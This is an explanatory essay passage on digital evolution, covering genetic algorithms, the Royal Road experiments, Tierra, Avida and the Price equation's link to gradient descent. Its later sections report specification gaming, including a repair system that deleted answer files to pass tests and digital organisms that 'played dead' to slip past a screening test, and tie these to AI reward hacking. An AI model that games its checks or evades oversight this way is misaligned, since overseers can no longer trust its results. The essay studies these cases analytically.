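According to the building-block hypothesis, crossover joins short, high-scoring schemas into longer ones that score higher still. On this view, a genetic algorithm solves a hard problem by finding good parts separately and then putting them together. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) remark in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that users of genetic algorithms generally take the hypothesis as "an article of faith".

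The schema theorem does not prove the building-block hypothesis. The theorem concerns schemas already in the population, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that it does not address how new ones arise. Under the hypothesis, crossover is the main source of progress, but in the theorem's formula it appears only as a loss, the factor that reduced 12 copies to 10.32.

Two parents that selection favours can also produce bad children. The strings 01111 and 10000 stand for widths of 15 and 16. 16 is the best width, and 15 ties with 17 for second. If the program cuts both strings after the first digit and swaps the ends, the children are 00000 and 11111. The first gives a field with no area, and the second gives one with an area of only 31.

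Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, notes that several researchers had already disputed that the schema theorem explains the power of genetic algorithms. He proposes to estimate an algorithm's performance from the relation between parents' fitness and their offspring's, and the two fence strings fail on that relation. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) objects that the hypothesis needs unacceptably strong assumptions about how fitness is distributed over the possible strings. Whether good parts combine well depends on the problem and how the programmer has encoded it, so no theorem about copying could settle it for every case.

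### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell and colleagues tested the hypothesis on problems they had designed to suit it. Each candidate was a string of 64 digits, divided into eight blocks of eight for scoring. A string earned points for each block that consisted entirely of ones, with bonuses for completing certain neighbouring pairs of blocks, either half of the string, or all 64 digits. The bonuses were meant to give crossover a "royal road" from small blocks to large ones.

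The first results seemed to support the hypothesis. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the best string, compared with 1,022 without crossover. A hill-climber, which improves a single string by small changes, never found the best string in 50 runs, although each run had as many evaluations as 2,000 generations of the genetic algorithm. Its highest score was 38 per cent of the maximum.

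The researchers expected the genetic algorithm to slow down when they removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, but its average time fell to 427 generations. With the bonuses, a string with two neighbouring blocks scored 32, while a string with one block scored 8. Copies of the better string soon took over the population, along with any zeros it had elsewhere. The algorithm then had to rediscover good blocks it had lost. The researchers call this hitchhiking, because useless digits spread by being in the same string as useful ones.

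Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, then used a simpler function called R1 and more rivals. R1 gives 8 points for each complete block and nothing for an incomplete one, so the best score is 64. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, describe the three hill-climbers, each of which starts from a random string:

- Steepest-ascent hill-climbing tries every single-digit change and makes the one that raises the score most. If none raises it, the program starts again from a new random string.
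- Next-ascent hill-climbing works through the digits from left to right and makes the first change that raises the score. It also starts again when it finds none.
- Random-mutation hill-climbing flips one digit at random and keeps the new string if its score is equal or higher.

The researchers ran each method 200 times and counted evaluations of the fitness function, because in most real applications these evaluations take nearly all of the computing time.

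| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string in R1 |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill-climbing | Never found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill-climbing | Never found within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill-climbing | 6,179 |

Random-mutation hill-climbing, the simplest method, was about ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm on a problem designed for genetic algorithms. It was faster because it kept changes that made no difference to the score. In R1, a single flip can raise the score only if some block already has seven of its eight ones. More than three-quarters of random strings have no such block, so the two stricter hill-climbers usually stopped making progress at once. Random-mutation hill-climbing could move among strings with equal scores until it happened to complete a block. It then kept that block, because any flip inside it would lower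 the score.

The researchers' analysis of random-mutation hill-climbing predicts its speed quite well. A single block of eight takes about 301 evaluations to complete. The second takes longer, because one flip in eight now falls on the finished block and accomplishes nothing. By the time seven blocks are complete, only one flip in eight is of any use. The total is about

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549,

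which is close to the measured 6,179.

The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking, which occurred even without the bonuses. Hitchhiking was worst for digits close to a successful block, because crossover rarely separates neighbours.

Populations and crossover may still be useful despite this result. Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealized genetic algorithm that draws an entirely new string each time, saves every complete block it finds and joins it at once to the others. They estimated that it would need only about 700 evaluations on R1. Each new string tests all eight blocks, whereas a single flip tests only one. Nobody could use this algorithm on a real problem, because the blocks that matter would have to be known in advance, but it gives a lower bound on the evaluations a real genetic algorithm would need.

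The researchers then tried to bring a real genetic algorithm closer to the ideal. They doubled the strings to 128 digits, enlarged the population to 500 and reduced the rewards for progress to keep one good string from taking over so quickly. A string's score rose by only 0.2 each time it reached a new level, from one complete block to sets of two, four and eight blocks. In 37 runs of each method, the genetic algorithm and random-mutation hill-climbing took about the same time to complete a first block. The genetic algorithm reached sets of two and four much faster, and it reached a set of four about twice as often. Neither method completed a set of eight within a million evaluations.

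Mitchell and Forrest conclude that the building-block hypothesis is not enough to identify the problems that suit genetic algorithms. Selection has to be strong enough to preserve good blocks, but slow enough to prevent hitchhiking. Mutation maintains variety in a population but also breaks good blocks. Howard and Sheppard (2004), in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, report that researchers had offered several explanations for the genetic algorithm's failure on R1, so hitchhiking may not fully explain it. The experiments also used artificial problems that their designers never meant to be realistic. The results refute the claim that ready-made building blocks are sufficient for a genetic algorithm to beat hill-climbing, but not the claim that genetic algorithms sometimes work by combining building blocks.

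### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published theorems showing that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates. This limits any claim to have found the best search method.

The fence problem shows why. Suppose someone shuffled the 32 areas at random among the 32 strings. The score of 01110 would then show only whether 01110 was the best string, with a score of 256. It would give no clue to which of the other strings might be best. Whatever order a program tried the strings in, the best one would be equally likely to come at any position, so the program would need 16.5 tests on average to find it. A program that always moved towards lower scores would do as well as one that moved towards higher ones.

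The theorems are consistent with genetic algorithms doing better than random guessing on real problems. In the real fence problem, unlike a randomly shuffled one, a field 14 metres wide has nearly the same area as one 15 metres wide, and a program can take advantage of this. The living world has similar regularities. A wolf with slightly longer legs usually runs slightly faster and can still digest meat. Natural selection only had to work on the kind of assignment of fitness to organisms that physics and biology provide, not on every imaginable one.

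The theorems imply that a search method can beat chance on average only if its steps match the problem in some way. This limits what we can infer from substrate neutrality, because the same steps may succeed on one fitness function and fail on another. Dennett's "guaranteed results" therefore cannot include good design on every problem.

### The programmer's part

The match between method and problem also depends on the encoding. In ordinary binary, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so a program that flips one digit at a time cannot move from one to the other in a single step. Every flip from 01111 gives a smaller field, so random-mutation hill-climbing, which won on R1, would stay at a width of 15 forever. In a Gray code, another way of writing numbers as binary strings, neighbouring numbers always differ by one digit. In the most common version, 15 is 01000 and 16 is 11000, and the hill-climber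 can reach the best width from anywhere, even though the field and the fence are the same. Mitchell and colleagues mention that Gray codes can also greatly improve genetic algorithms on some problems.

The programmer also defines success by writing what Miłkowski calls the evaluate() function. If the farmer's programmer had mistakenly scored fields by width instead of area, the same steps would have favoured 11111, a strip 31 metres wide and one metre long. In this respect, a genetic algorithm resembles gradient descent more than natural selection. Programs that reproduce without a programmed score are a better test of whether selection can work without an externally defined measure of success.

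How closely a genetic algorithm resembles natural selection also depends on its designer's aim. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) distinguishes two aims in the field that grew out of this work: building good optimization methods, and simulating evolution faithfully enough to learn about it. Grimmer argues that the first has received much more attention, and that many supposedly new algorithms rest on superficial biological metaphors. An engineer whose program works better with an unnatural form of selection has good reason to keep it. If such a program designs a good wing, that is evidence that the engineer's method works, but only weak evidence about biology.

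Genetic algorithms support the claim that natural selection's basic steps can improve things without flesh, DNA or foresight. This bears on premise 1 of the argument from evolution to AI, that natural selection is a mindless optimizer. It does not bear on whether selection tends to produce beings with goals, because the string 01110 describes a good field but has no goal of its own.

Hitchhiking is relevant to acquired goals because it is another way for selected things to have features that did not help them get selected. In the Royal Road experiments, zeros spread through the population although they contributed nothing to the score. Genes can spread in the same way when they lie near a useful gene on a chromosome. However, hitchhiking depends on copying whole stretches of a string together, which gradient descent does not do. The Royal Road experiments are therefore not evidence that gradient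 descent leaves useless features in a model, though it may do so for other reasons.

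## Artificial life: experiments with evolving programs

In 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton organized the first workshop on artificial life, at Los Alamos in New Mexico. He argued that life is a matter of organization, not material, so biologists should study "life as it could be" as well as the one example found on Earth. Dennett's argument requires only that natural selection can run in other materials. Langton went further and thought that what evolved in them could be alive. A program might evolve without being alive, so experiments with evolving programs can support Dennett even if Langton was wrong.

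They support him only if the programs really evolve, and Miłkowski thinks evolutionary algorithms only describe evolution. Robert Pennock, a philosopher who has worked on such experiments, argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that digital evolution is a simulation in one sense and real evolution in another. On his account, a simulation captures some relevant property of its target and omits others, and the purpose of the study determines which properties are relevant. An evolving program is therefore only a simulation for someone studying cells and DNA, but an instance of evolution for someone studying what happens when variants reproduce unequally.

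Huneman, another philosopher of science, argues that artificial-life simulations can offer only candidate explanations for patterns in the living world, where each cause acts alongside many others. This is compatible with Pennock's view. Even if programs undergo natural selection and some become parasites, tapeworms may have evolved for a different reason. Talbott (2008), in *Digital Evolution?*, is more dismissive and writes of "supposedly living, evolving computer code". His doubt about "living" is easier to share than his doubt about "evolving", because we can test whether programs evolve by checking them against Lewontin's three conditions.

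### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted "to synthesize rather than simulate life", as he put it in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. The programs in his system, Tierra, copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Unlike a genetic algorithm, Tierra has no fitness function.

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) starts with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, in a memory that holds 60,000. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then reserves a free block of memory of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and releases the copy, which starts to run as well. This takes a little over 800 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs fill 80 per cent of the memory.

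One routine, the slicer, gives each program a turn on the processor. Another, the reaper, starts deleting programs when memory is 80 per cent full. It generally takes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move up the queue. Tierra also flips a random bit of memory about once every 10,000 instructions and makes further errors during copying.

Shorter programs soon appeared, some with only 45 instructions. They had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone. A Tierra program cannot overwrite a neighbour's memory, but it can run the neighbour's code. When a program calls a routine, the system looks for the nearest stretch of code with a matching marker, even if that code belongs to another program. The short programs, which Ray called parasites, therefore ran their neighbours' copying routines. They did the neighbours no direct harm, but they had less to copy, so they reproduced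 faster and took up space.

Some hosts then became immune, and some parasites evolved a way round the immunity. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, and later ones were cheats that exploited the groups.

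Ray had expected to adjust Tierra for years before anything interesting happened. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Tierra produced complex interactions like these the first time it ran without crashing. The programs also became more efficient. *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, reported in 1992 that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

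Ray thought that selection by a programmed score "can never be as creative as natural selection", and the parasites are evidence for his view. Running a neighbour's code became an advantage only because the memory was full of neighbours with useful code, and not because anyone had written a rule to reward it.

Ray's choices affected which programs could succeed. Short programs have an advantage if every program gets equal turns on the processor, because they finish copying sooner, but not if turns grow in proportion to length. Ray also designed Tierra's programming language so that mutated programs would often still work, because he considered ordinary machine languages too brittle to evolve. Tierra shows that selection can work without an explicit fitness score, but not that it will work in a language that wasn't designed to tolerate mutation.

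### Avida

Darwin worried about organs as complex as the eye, which could hardly appear in one step. He thought they must have evolved through simpler stages, some of which may have served other purposes. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this idea in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using Avida, another system of self-copying programs.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program with 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. About one new copy in five contained a mutation, and each new copy replaced an existing program, so the population stayed the same size.

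A program gained extra processor time if it performed any of nine logic functions on binary numbers. The hardest was EQU, which compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits agree, so 1100 and 1010 produce 1001. Avida has only one logic instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 when both digits are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs, plus instructions that move numbers to the right places. The easiest functions doubled a program's processor time, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

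| Functions that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but it never evolved when none of them was rewarded, even though populations without those rewards produced more programs. They produced an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. Even 21.5 million is tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions.

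Lenski and colleagues traced one of the successful populations mutation by mutation. In the first program that performed EQU, removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed the function, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had disabled the simple NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this defect. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the program that performed EQU, the program lost that function, so the mutation had been necessary. They found the same pattern in three of the 23 successful populations. Random-mutation hill-climbing, which performed best on R1, never accepts a lower score, so it could not have taken such a step.

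Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. Their reply is fair if the question is whether selection can build something complex when useful intermediates exist, but the experiment cannot show how often they exist in nature. The researchers also chose which calculations earned processor time, which makes Avida more like a genetic algorithm than Tierra is, although Avida's programs still copy themselves.

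### Survival of the flattest

In 2001 Claus Wilke and others found that the digital organisms that copy themselves fastest do not always win. According to Grimmer's summary, high mutation rates favour programs that tolerate mutations over programs with the highest fitness. Wilke's group named this "survival of the flattest". If we picture fitness as height, a fast but fragile program stands on a narrow peak, where a small change in any direction greatly reduces its fitness, while a slower but sturdier program stands on a plateau, where small changes matter less.

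Suppose a fragile program makes ten copies in the time that a sturdy one makes seven. Every mutation ruins the fragile program, but only one in five ruins the sturdy one. If 10 per cent of copies mutate, the fragile program leaves 9 working copies and the sturdy one about 6.9. If 60 per cent mutate, the fragile program leaves 4 and the sturdy one about 6.2.

Genetic programming, which breeds programs to solve problems, has a related effect. Lehman and colleagues describe how the programs fill up with junk code that does nothing. The junk does not raise a program's score, but a random change is more likely to fall on it than on important code, so the program's offspring are more likely to work. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, selection reduced it to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so this helped in the short term, but it stopped further improvement.

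A written score is therefore an incomplete guide to what selection favours, because a candidate also has to leave offspring that score well. Something similar may happen in machine learning. Grimmer cites work from 2023 that compares survival of the flattest with "flat minima", settings of a neural network's parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. The comparison is about robustness and does not bear on what a network might pursue.

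### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that a person wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would arise without one. They started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the system paired the strings at random, joined each pair, ran it as one program, and separated the halves. A string could overwrite itself or its partner, but there were no births, deaths or scores.

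In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 rounds. The researchers doubted that these programs had been present from the start, because only three runs in 1,000 had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22 per cent when they planted one working self-copier at the beginning. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers switched off random mutation. They concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because the programs rewrote themselves and one another.

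*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, weakened this conclusion. The 2024 experiments could detect self-copiers only after they had spread. The follow-up used a test that identifies individual self-copiers, which allowed the team to compare interaction between programs with random string generation.

| Source of the strings | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
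|---|---|
| Programs that interact | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was about six times as fast as uniform random sampling, but sampling strings with more instructions was about eleven times as fast as interaction. Adding the value 64, which helps programs copy to the right place because each string is 64 bytes long, made sampling more than fifty times as fast. These adjustments rely on some knowledge of the language, but they suggest that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find self-copiers. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes an earlier result that also supports this view, in which the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs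 by random search and then evolved them further.

Self-copiers still need to interact with other strings to spread, since a string that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto. On this evidence, chance can produce the first self-copier, and selection begins once some strings copy themselves more successfully than others. This removes a possible objection to Tierra and Avida, that digital evolution works only when a person supplies the first organism.

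The substrate affects whether evolution starts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also obtained self-copiers in versions of the programming language Forth and with the instructions of real processors from the 1970s, but none appeared in billions of executions of a minimal language called SUBLEQ. SUBLEQ can support self-copying, because when they planted a self-copier, its copies quickly and often took over. But it seems very unlikely to produce the first one unaided. The shortest they could write took 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

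The results of selection can also depend on the material. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature and with that particular chip's quirks. When Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, performance fell, apparently because those parts had been affecting the circuit electromagnetically. Selection works the same way on any chip that can carry out its steps, but a design evolved on one chip may not work on another.

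This is compatible with Dennett's view, because he claimed that the procedure is substrate-neutral, not that all its products are. The experiments strongly support his claim. Populations in several quite different programming languages evolved by the same basic steps, and those in Tierra produced parasites and defences that nobody had programmed.

### Open-ended evolution

Ray believed that Tierra's evolution was open-ended. Turney uses a definition by Tim Taylor and others, who require "a continual stream of novel organisms" rather than a state in which nothing fundamentally new appears. By that standard, Ray's claim has not held up well. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) says that how evolution leads to ever greater complexity remains poorly understood and hard to simulate. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*,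 says that simulations eventually reach diminishing returns.

Turney argues that the usual conditions of variation, heredity and selection are enough only for a limited kind of evolution. He adds fission, in which a thing divides into its parts; fusion, in which separate things join as parts of a new whole; and cooperation, in which the parts give up some reproductive success for the whole.

His examples include the cells of animals and plants. Most of these cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and descend from free-living microbes that once entered other microbes. Selection among separate microbes could make each kind better at living alone, but the combined cell required a fusion and a way to keep its parts from competing at the expense of the whole. Some mitochondrial genes have since moved into the host cell's genome, so the mitochondria can no longer leave. Cancer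 is a failure of such controls, in which cells multiply at the body's expense.

Turney tests his conditions on seven major transitions in biology, seven in human culture, and the origin of language, and finds that the conditions account for all of them. This only shows that the conditions fit a history already known. He also says that the conditions make such transitions possible, not probable. A better test would be to build a system that meets them and see whether it keeps producing new kinds of organism.

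The digital worlds may also be too small. An Avida run in the 2003 study lasted about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, with only 3,600 programs alive at once. Life on Earth has had billions of years and vastly larger populations. Whichever explanation is right, we cannot infer from these experiments how likely natural selection is to produce intelligence, or any other feature that took billions of years to evolve.

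### High scores and missed intentions

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of digital evolution that had surprised them, and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Several involve a candidate that earned a high score without doing what the experimenter wanted.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of blocks and simple neural networks that moved their joints. Many eventually walked, swam or jumped. But in his first attempts on land, he scored each creature by its average speed over ten seconds, and the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid. They moved by falling over, and some turned somersaults on the way down. A tall body has potential energy, which falling converts into speed without working legs. Sims solved the problem by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

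GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each version by how many tests it passes. The tests for one sorting program checked that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely the output matched correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files. That version and all its competitors then received perfect scores, because the test had nothing to compare their output with.

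Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed the edible objects every generation, so no network could inherit the answer. But they always alternated food and poison. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and switched between eating and not eating, based only on whether the last object had been good or bad. This worked perfectly until the researchers randomized the order.

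Charles Ofria, who worked on the Avida study, wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction so that he could study their tolerance of mutations separately. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway. The test always supplied the same input numbers, and some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers. They survived the test and then reproduced quickly in the main population.

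Ofria next gave the test random inputs like those in the main population. Mutants evolved that performed speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and if it passed, it could still benefit from the task later. Ofria finally succeeded by measuring reproduction rates in the main population and deleting any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

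Lehman and colleagues looked for surprises, so we can't use their collection to estimate how often such failures happen. But they say the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers intended to select and what they selected. They also connect these cases with AI safety, where researchers worry about systems that earn a reward in ways nobody wanted.

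The falling creatures and the empty list did well by the selection criterion, but the criterion poorly described what the experimenters wanted. Like most of the cases, they do not illustrate premise 3 of the argument from evolution to AI, which is about a difference between the selection criterion and the acquired goal.

The networks that alternated between eating and not eating come closer. Their rule scored perfectly as long as food and poison alternated, but it failed when the order changed, just as a rule of going to red things would fail in a maze with blue doors. But this is still a difference between two rules of behaviour. The networks had almost no internal connections, and there is no reason to think they had a goal.

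### Behaviour without goals

Ofria's organisms behaved as if they were deceiving him, which Lehman and colleagues call "playing dead". Selection can explain this behaviour without an intention to deceive. Mutants that reproduced quickly during the test died, while those that happened to stop reproducing on the test's inputs survived. Like Dennett's cuckoo chick, the organisms did not need to represent why their behaviour helped them. Nor did Tierra's parasites, which needed only a call to a routine they did not contain.

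To find out whether an evolved program has a goal, researchers would need to change its circumstances and see whether it reaches the same result another way. The Tierra and Avida studies instead measured things such as how fast programs copied themselves and which functions they could perform.

In one experiment in the Lehman collection, an evolved program kept track of something it could not sense. Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded digital organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalized them for stepping off it. The organisms could sense whether they were on the trail and when to turn, but not where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best to go one step too far. But one evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end. On a longer trail, however, an organism that stops after a fixed number of steps would stop before reaching all the food.

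## Mathematical results linking selection to gradient descent

Tierra and Avida show that selection can work inside a computer, but developers train most AI systems by gradient descent, in which nothing reproduces. Several researchers have looked for a mathematical link between selection and gradient descent, either by deriving gradient descent from a model of evolution or by deriving both from a single equation.

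### The Price equation

Much of this work starts from an equation that George Price published in 1970. The equation splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. Yudkowsky also uses it in his essays on evolution.

Suppose we sort the parents in a population into types. A type makes up a share *q* of the parents and has the trait value *z*. Let *q*′ be the share of the offspring that descend from that type, and *z*′ the average trait of those offspring. Adding up over all the types (Σ), the change in the average trait is

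Δz̄ = Σ *q*′*z*′ − Σ *qz*.

If we subtract Σ *q*′*z* and add it back, we can regroup this as

Δz̄ = Σ (*q*′ − *q*)*z* + Σ *q*′(*z*′ − *z*).

The sum containing *q*′ − *q* is the selection part, which is zero if all types leave the same number of offspring per parent. The sum containing *z*′ − *z* is the transmission part, which is zero if offspring match their parents on average.

Now let *w* be a type's relative fitness, meaning its offspring per parent divided by the population's average. Then *q*′ = *wq*, and the selection part equals the covariance of *w* and *z*, a measure of how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together:

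Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + transmission part.

As an example, take three types whose fitness equals their trait value and whose offspring always match them. The average fitness is 1.70.

| Trait value and fitness | Share of parents | Relative fitness | Share of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.588 | 0.294 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.176 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.765 | 0.353 |

The average trait rises from 1.70 to about 2.06, a change of 0.359. We can get the same number another way, because a covariance always equals a slope times a variance. Relative fitness rises by 1/1.70, or 0.588, for each unit of the trait. The variance of the trait among the parents is 0.61, and 0.588 × 0.61 is 0.359.

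A step of gradient descent has the same form. In the earlier example with one parameter, the slope of the loss was −8 and the learning rate was 0.1, so the parameter moved by 0.8. Selection moves the average trait by a slope times the population's variance. The variance sets the size of the step, as the learning rate does, but no developer chooses it. If all the organisms had the same trait, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average, however useful a different trait might be.

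The transmission part can cancel some of this increase. If the offspring of type 3 averaged 2.5, the transmission part would be 0.353 × (−0.5), or about −0.176, and the average trait value would rise by only 0.18.

Frank (2017) emphasizes in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* that the equation applies to any population whose members we can trace from one time to another. One of his examples is commuters. If more people take the train and people's opinion of trains also changes, the selection part of the equation covers the change in numbers and the transmission part covers the change in opinion.

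The equation is so general that it cannot be used to distinguish selection from luck. If a flood happens to drown the short-legged wolves, leg length and surviving offspring will covary just as they would if those wolves had starved. The equation describes a change after it has happened, but predicting one requires knowing what causes the differences in fitness.

### Fisher's theorem and Lande's equation

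If the trait is fitness itself, the Price equation leads to a famous result that Ronald Fisher published in 1930, his fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for populations without mutation:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness.

In the example above, this is 0.61/1.70, which is again 0.359. Variance is never negative, so mean fitness in this model can never fall, and it rises until only the fittest type is left.

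Our example population would therefore stop at a trait value of 3, even if an organism with a value of 4 would do better. Without mutation, selection can only change the proportions of types that already exist. Gradient descent would keep going, because it calculates the slope at its current position and does not need a better model to exist already.

In the 1970s Russell Lande described how selection changes several traits at once:

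Δz̄ = **G** ∇ ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of average traits and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. ∇ ln W̄ is the list of slopes of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to each average trait. **G** is a table of the heritable variance of each trait and the heritable covariance of each pair. If the traits follow a bell curve, the slopes in the Price equation equal those in Lande's. Grimmer writes that this equation "is literally gradient ascent", which is gradient descent with the sign reversed.

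The covariances in **G** can nonetheless produce results that plain gradient ascent would not. Suppose that wolves with longer legs also tend to have heavier bones. Both traits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Longer legs raise fitness, with a slope of 0.2, while heavier bones lower it slightly, with a slope of −0.05. The changes in one generation are

legs: 1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.16

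bones: 0.8 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.05) = 0.11.

Bones get heavier, even though heavy bones reduce fitness, because the wolves with good legs also have heavy bones. Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 1 would have made the bones lighter by 0.05. So even when selection follows a gradient, it may produce features that plain gradient ascent would have reduced.

### The force-metric-bias law

In 2025 Frank used the Price equation to put selection and most common training methods into one formula, which he calls the force-metric-bias law:

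Δθ = **Mf** + **b** + ξ

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δθ is the change in the parameters, or in biology the change in the average traits.
- **f**, the force, is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter.
- **M**, the metric, determines how far the parameters move in each direction for a given force.
- **b**, the bias, covers steady changes that do not come from the force, such as momentum.
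- ξ is random noise that averages zero.

Natural selection and gradient descent differ in where the force and metric come from. In natural selection, the force is a slope across many variants in a population, and the metric is their variance. As the variants become more alike, the slope approaches the gradient at a single point. A method that trains one model can calculate that gradient directly and use another metric, such as a fixed step size.

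| Procedure | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of relative fitness on each trait | Variances and covariances of the traits | Changes between parents and offspring | Luck in survival and reproduction |
| Newton's method | Gradient at the current point | Inverse of the curvature at that point | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient, estimated from a mini-batch | The same step size for every parameter | None | Random choice of examples |
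| Adam | Gradient, estimated from a mini-batch | A separate step size for each parameter | Momentum from earlier gradients | Random choice of examples |

Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In the one-parameter example, the slope at θ = 1 is −8 and the curvature is 4, so Newton's method raises θ by 2 and reaches the exact answer, 3, in one step. Large networks have too many parameters for this to be practical, because a full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair.

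Adam is a widely used version of stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on mini-batches. It keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and shrinks the steps of parameters whose average is large. If one parameter's gradient is always 100 and another's is always 1, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far, but Adam moves both by about the same amount. Adam also keeps a running average of the gradients themselves, which gives it momentum. If this average puts 90 per cent of its weight on the past, a parameter whose gradient suddenly drops to zero still moves about 90 per cent as far on the next step.

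The formula makes it easier to see which parts of these methods correspond. But Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts", not an empirical hypothesis. No observation could refute it, because the bias and noise terms can account for whatever the force and metric leave out. Adam's momentum and an animal's harmful mutations both count as bias, though they have little else in common. The formula would even cover a developer typing in new parameters by hand, if we treated the whole change as bias.

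Grimmer calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative". We can use it to sort the parts of a given algorithm, but not to work out what kind of reproduction or fitness function would produce that algorithm, or whether any would.

### Gradient descent from random mutation

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves a more informative result, that a specific process of random mutation applied to a single neural network behaves like gradient descent. At every step, the process adds a small random number to each parameter and measures the loss again. If the loss has not risen, it keeps the change. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise undoes it. Physicists use this acceptance rule to simulate particles, with β corresponding to the inverse of temperature. A higher β makes the rule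 accept harmful changes less often.

Suppose that the network has one parameter, the loss rises by 2 for each unit of that parameter, and β is 1. For simplicity, let the mutation be either +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The rule always accepts −0.1, which lowers the loss. It accepts +0.1, which raises the loss by 0.2, about 82 per cent of the time. The average movement is therefore

½ × (−0.1) + ½ × 0.82 × 0.1 ≈ −0.009.

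Whitelam and colleagues prove that for very small mutations, the average movement matches gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations. In this example, the learning rate would be 0.005 and the predicted movement −0.010, which is already close. Any single run is also very noisy. In simulations with mutations of ordinary size, they found the correspondence in both shallow and deep networks.

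They also consider an infinite β, where the rule never accepts a rise in the loss. This is random-mutation hill-climbing, the method that beat the genetic algorithm on R1, applied to continuous parameters. On average it still moves down the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. About half of all very small mutations lower the loss, however steep the slope is, and the rule accepts all of those and no others.

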